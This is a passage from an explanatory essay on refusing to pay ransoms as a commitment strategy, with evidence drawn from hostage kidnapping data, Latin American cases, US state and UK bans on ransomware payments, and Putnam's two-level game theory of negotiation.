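These totals can't settle the question because they don't account for how many people from each country kidnappers could reach. If three times as many Americans as French citizens were living or travelling in dangerous places, and 225 Americans and 143 French citizens were taken hostage, each American faced about half the risk that each French citizen did. The Council on Foreign Relations has argued that kidnappers are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but it describes the evidence as largely anecdotal.

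### Why do the studies disagree?

Brandt and colleagues looked at what followed concessions over time, while New America compared countries, so their questions were partly different. Both findings can be true if kidnappers take whichever foreigners they can find.

Suppose half the foreigners in a region come from countries that pay 90% of the time, and the other half from countries that never pay. If kidnappers can't tell the two groups apart beforehand, they win a ransom 45% of the time, above the 20% that made kidnapping worthwhile in the earlier example, so they keep taking both. The paying countries' concessions put everyone's citizens at risk, but comparing kidnapping rates by nationality would show no effect of paying. The countries that refuse are like hidden refusers among too many adaptive targets, even though their policies are public, because kidnappers learn a victim's nationality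 too late.

A 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins summarises, supports this explanation. They found that jihadist groups mostly kidnapped whoever they had the opportunity to seize, and that France's reputation for paying had not led to a discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens. They acknowledged that ransoms might still encourage such groups to kidnap more people in general.

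Secret payments make the comparison harder. European governments deny paying, so researchers have to rely on press reports to decide who conceded. Kidnappers may know more than the researchers do. They may also believe a ransom was paid when it wasn't, in which case the refusal to pay doesn't deter them. In 2014, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after Qatar negotiated his release. Everyone involved denied that a ransom had been paid, but many people assumed one had.

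Some kidnappers don't care about the policy. Jenkins attributes 118 of the 356 kidnappings to unknown groups, apparently mostly criminal gangs who wanted cash and didn't mind whether it came from a family or a government. Other kidnappers wanted publicity, a shield against air strikes, or concessions from a different government.

### What happens to the hostages

Refusal has a clearer association with how hostages are treated than with how many are taken. The murder rates below follow from New America's counts for 2001–2016:

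| Nationality | Hostages taken | Murdered | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from EU countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four of its American hostages there died.

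Policy probably isn't the only reason. Jihadists were especially hostile to the United States, which was fighting them in several countries. But they were hostile to France too, and French hostages did much better. France announced a tougher line in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that. At least five of those 12 were connected with attempted or threatened rescues, so they may have had more to do with raids than with ransoms. France also went on paying in some cases.

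These rates allow a rough test of whether refusing to pay saves lives. If policy explains the whole gap between 18% and 4%, refusing reduces the number of Americans murdered only if it prevents more than three quarters of kidnappings. Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate, 87% more kidnappings after concessions, implies that refusing prevents a little under half. If policy explains only half the gap, preventing about 38% of kidnappings is enough, and even their lowest estimate for 2001–2013 is just high enough. The answer therefore depends on how much of the gap is due to policy, which nobody has measured. The calculation also leaves out the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money.

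Killing a hostage would be a loss to the kidnapper in the threat game, but in practice it isn't always one. Jenkins notes that a group holding hostages from several countries may kill some to put more pressure on the governments and families of the others. Citizens of a country that refuses to pay are the obvious choice, since they won't bring in a ransom anyway. Killing them builds the kidnapper's own reputation for carrying out threats.

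### When kidnappers can choose another target

South American governments tried both conceding to kidnappers and refusing at about the same time. In September 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Guerrillas kidnapped three more foreign diplomats over the next 15 months, and the number of prisoners released rose to 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused to release prisoners, but kidnappings continued there too, many of them for publicity and without any demand.

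Argentina's government also refused to pay. The guerrillas turned to companies, which paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The refusal may have protected officials, but it moved the danger to executives. If American companies withdrew their foreign managers, kidnappers took local employees instead.

Preventing everyone from paying would close off this alternative. Italy and Colombia each outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect, according to Jenkins. A family can pay in secret, and few prosecutors want to charge the parents of a kidnapped child. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers reduces kidnapping most. People routinely paid ransoms within the United States, but kidnappers there were likely to go to prison, and kidnapping remained uncommon. In the worked example, a greater risk of prison corresponds to a higher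 cost of an attempt, which deters kidnappers whatever they think about the victim's willingness to pay.

### Bans on paying computer criminals

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock or steal an organisation's data so they can demand payment. It should be a better test of refusing to pay than terrorism, because most ransomware attackers want only money.

North Carolina used a state budget to ban its public bodies from paying ransoms to cyberattackers, and Florida followed some months later. StateScoop reports that North Carolina's law covers the whole public sector, including the courts, schools and the state university, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions. North Carolina also forbids officials to communicate with attackers, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. An official there can't give in without breaking the law, much like one of Schelling's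 agents with fixed instructions.

Nobody has shown that these laws reduced attacks. In *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024) write that attacks have not clearly decreased on governments that barred themselves from paying. They co-chair the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group that advises on policy, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the group has made the same point about North Carolina and Florida. But the memo gives no figures and no comparison with similar states. If attacks on public bodies doubled elsewhere but stayed level in North Carolina, the ban could have halved the number the state would otherwise have faced.

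There are also reasons to expect a weak effect. Ransomware attackers often break into whatever network has a weakness and find out later whose it is. By then, locking the data takes little extra effort. If finishing the attack costs them $1,000 more and they would demand $500,000, they gain on average when the chance of payment is above one in 500. Such a threat is worth making against almost anyone, so a ban can protect a victim at that stage only if attackers are nearly certain it will hold.

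Attackers may doubt a commitment not to pay most when the victim is a hospital. Daniel and colleagues warn that criminals could test a ban by attacking the services a government can least bear to lose, the same problem as with a highly valued hostage. Criminals would know to target these services if the ban exempted them, but without exemptions, desperate organisations might pay in secret, and the police would then learn less about the attacks.

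The co-chairs therefore want governments to meet 16 milestones first, which they expect to take several years. Many of the milestones, such as setting up a fund to help victims recover, would make refusing less painful. In the pay-4-or-lose-6 game, a target with good backups might lose only 3 by refusing. He would then refuse to pay 4 even without a law or vow, though the threatener could still ask him for 2.

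### Britain's planned ban

Britain plans a broader ban on ransom payments. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that schools, councils, hospitals and the rest of the public sector would no longer be allowed to pay, nor would operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The government intends to put the ban into the National Security Bill, so it isn't yet law. Many central government departments already can't pay, but according to the legal commentary site Mondaq, the assumption that a wider ban will make public bodies less attractive targets remains untested.

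Attackers will be able to recognise some of these refusers but not others. Councils are easy to identify. The government will tell infrastructure companies if the ban covers them but, for security reasons, won't publish a full list. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, asked a government spokesperson how the ban would deter attackers who couldn't tell whether a victim was barred from paying, and got no answer.

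Criminals may still attack a company on the secret list because they don't know it is barred from paying, and the company then can't pay to end the attack. Suppose an attack costs criminals 1, a ransom is worth 10, and companies that are free to pay do so 30% of the time. If the attackers can't tell companies apart, they keep attacking until more than two thirds of the companies are barred. A public list would let careful attackers avoid the barred companies, but it would also show hostile states which companies matter most.

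Any attackers who avoid public bodies can still attack private businesses. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* considered a complete ban and a system for controlling all ransomware payments. In 2025 the government committed to developing such a system, so that officials could stop some payments in advance, but the December announcement doesn't mention it. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours, but will have to disclose a payment only after making it. These reports could eventually show whether attacks move from the sectors that can't pay to those that can.

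### Do tied hands win better terms?

Governments negotiating with each other face less brutal pressure, but Schelling expected them to benefit in the same way from a legislature or public that won't let them concede. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea into a theory of "two-level games", in which a negotiator has to reach a deal abroad and then get it approved at home. Putnam called the set of deals that would win approval the "win-set", and argued that a smaller one can be an advantage.

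Suppose two governments are dividing 10, and each could get approval for any share of at least 3. The first government's share can then be anything from 3 to 7. If its legislature insists on at least 6, its share must be between 6 and 7. If the legislature insists on at least 8, no deal is possible. Putnam's examples include the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, in which American officials warned Panama that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

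Later research supports parts of this. In a survey experiment published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. A public commitment can therefore make backing down politically damaging, as Schelling assumed, but the experiment doesn't show whether the other side gives way. In 1993, Putnam, Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson collected case studies of international negotiations and found that leaders seldom restricted their own options on purpose, and that doing so rarely worked. Leaders generally preferred to stay free to make a deal.

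Constraints that a leader hasn't chosen may be more convincing. Simon Hug and Thomas König studied the negotiations over the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, comparing what the 15 governments wanted with the approval they would need at home. About half of the issues were dropped, and governments with tougher approval requirements were better at getting rid of proposals they disliked. The requirements were public. Every member also had to agree to the treaty, so the others couldn't go ahead without a constrained government, whereas kidnappers and computer criminals can nearly always find another target.
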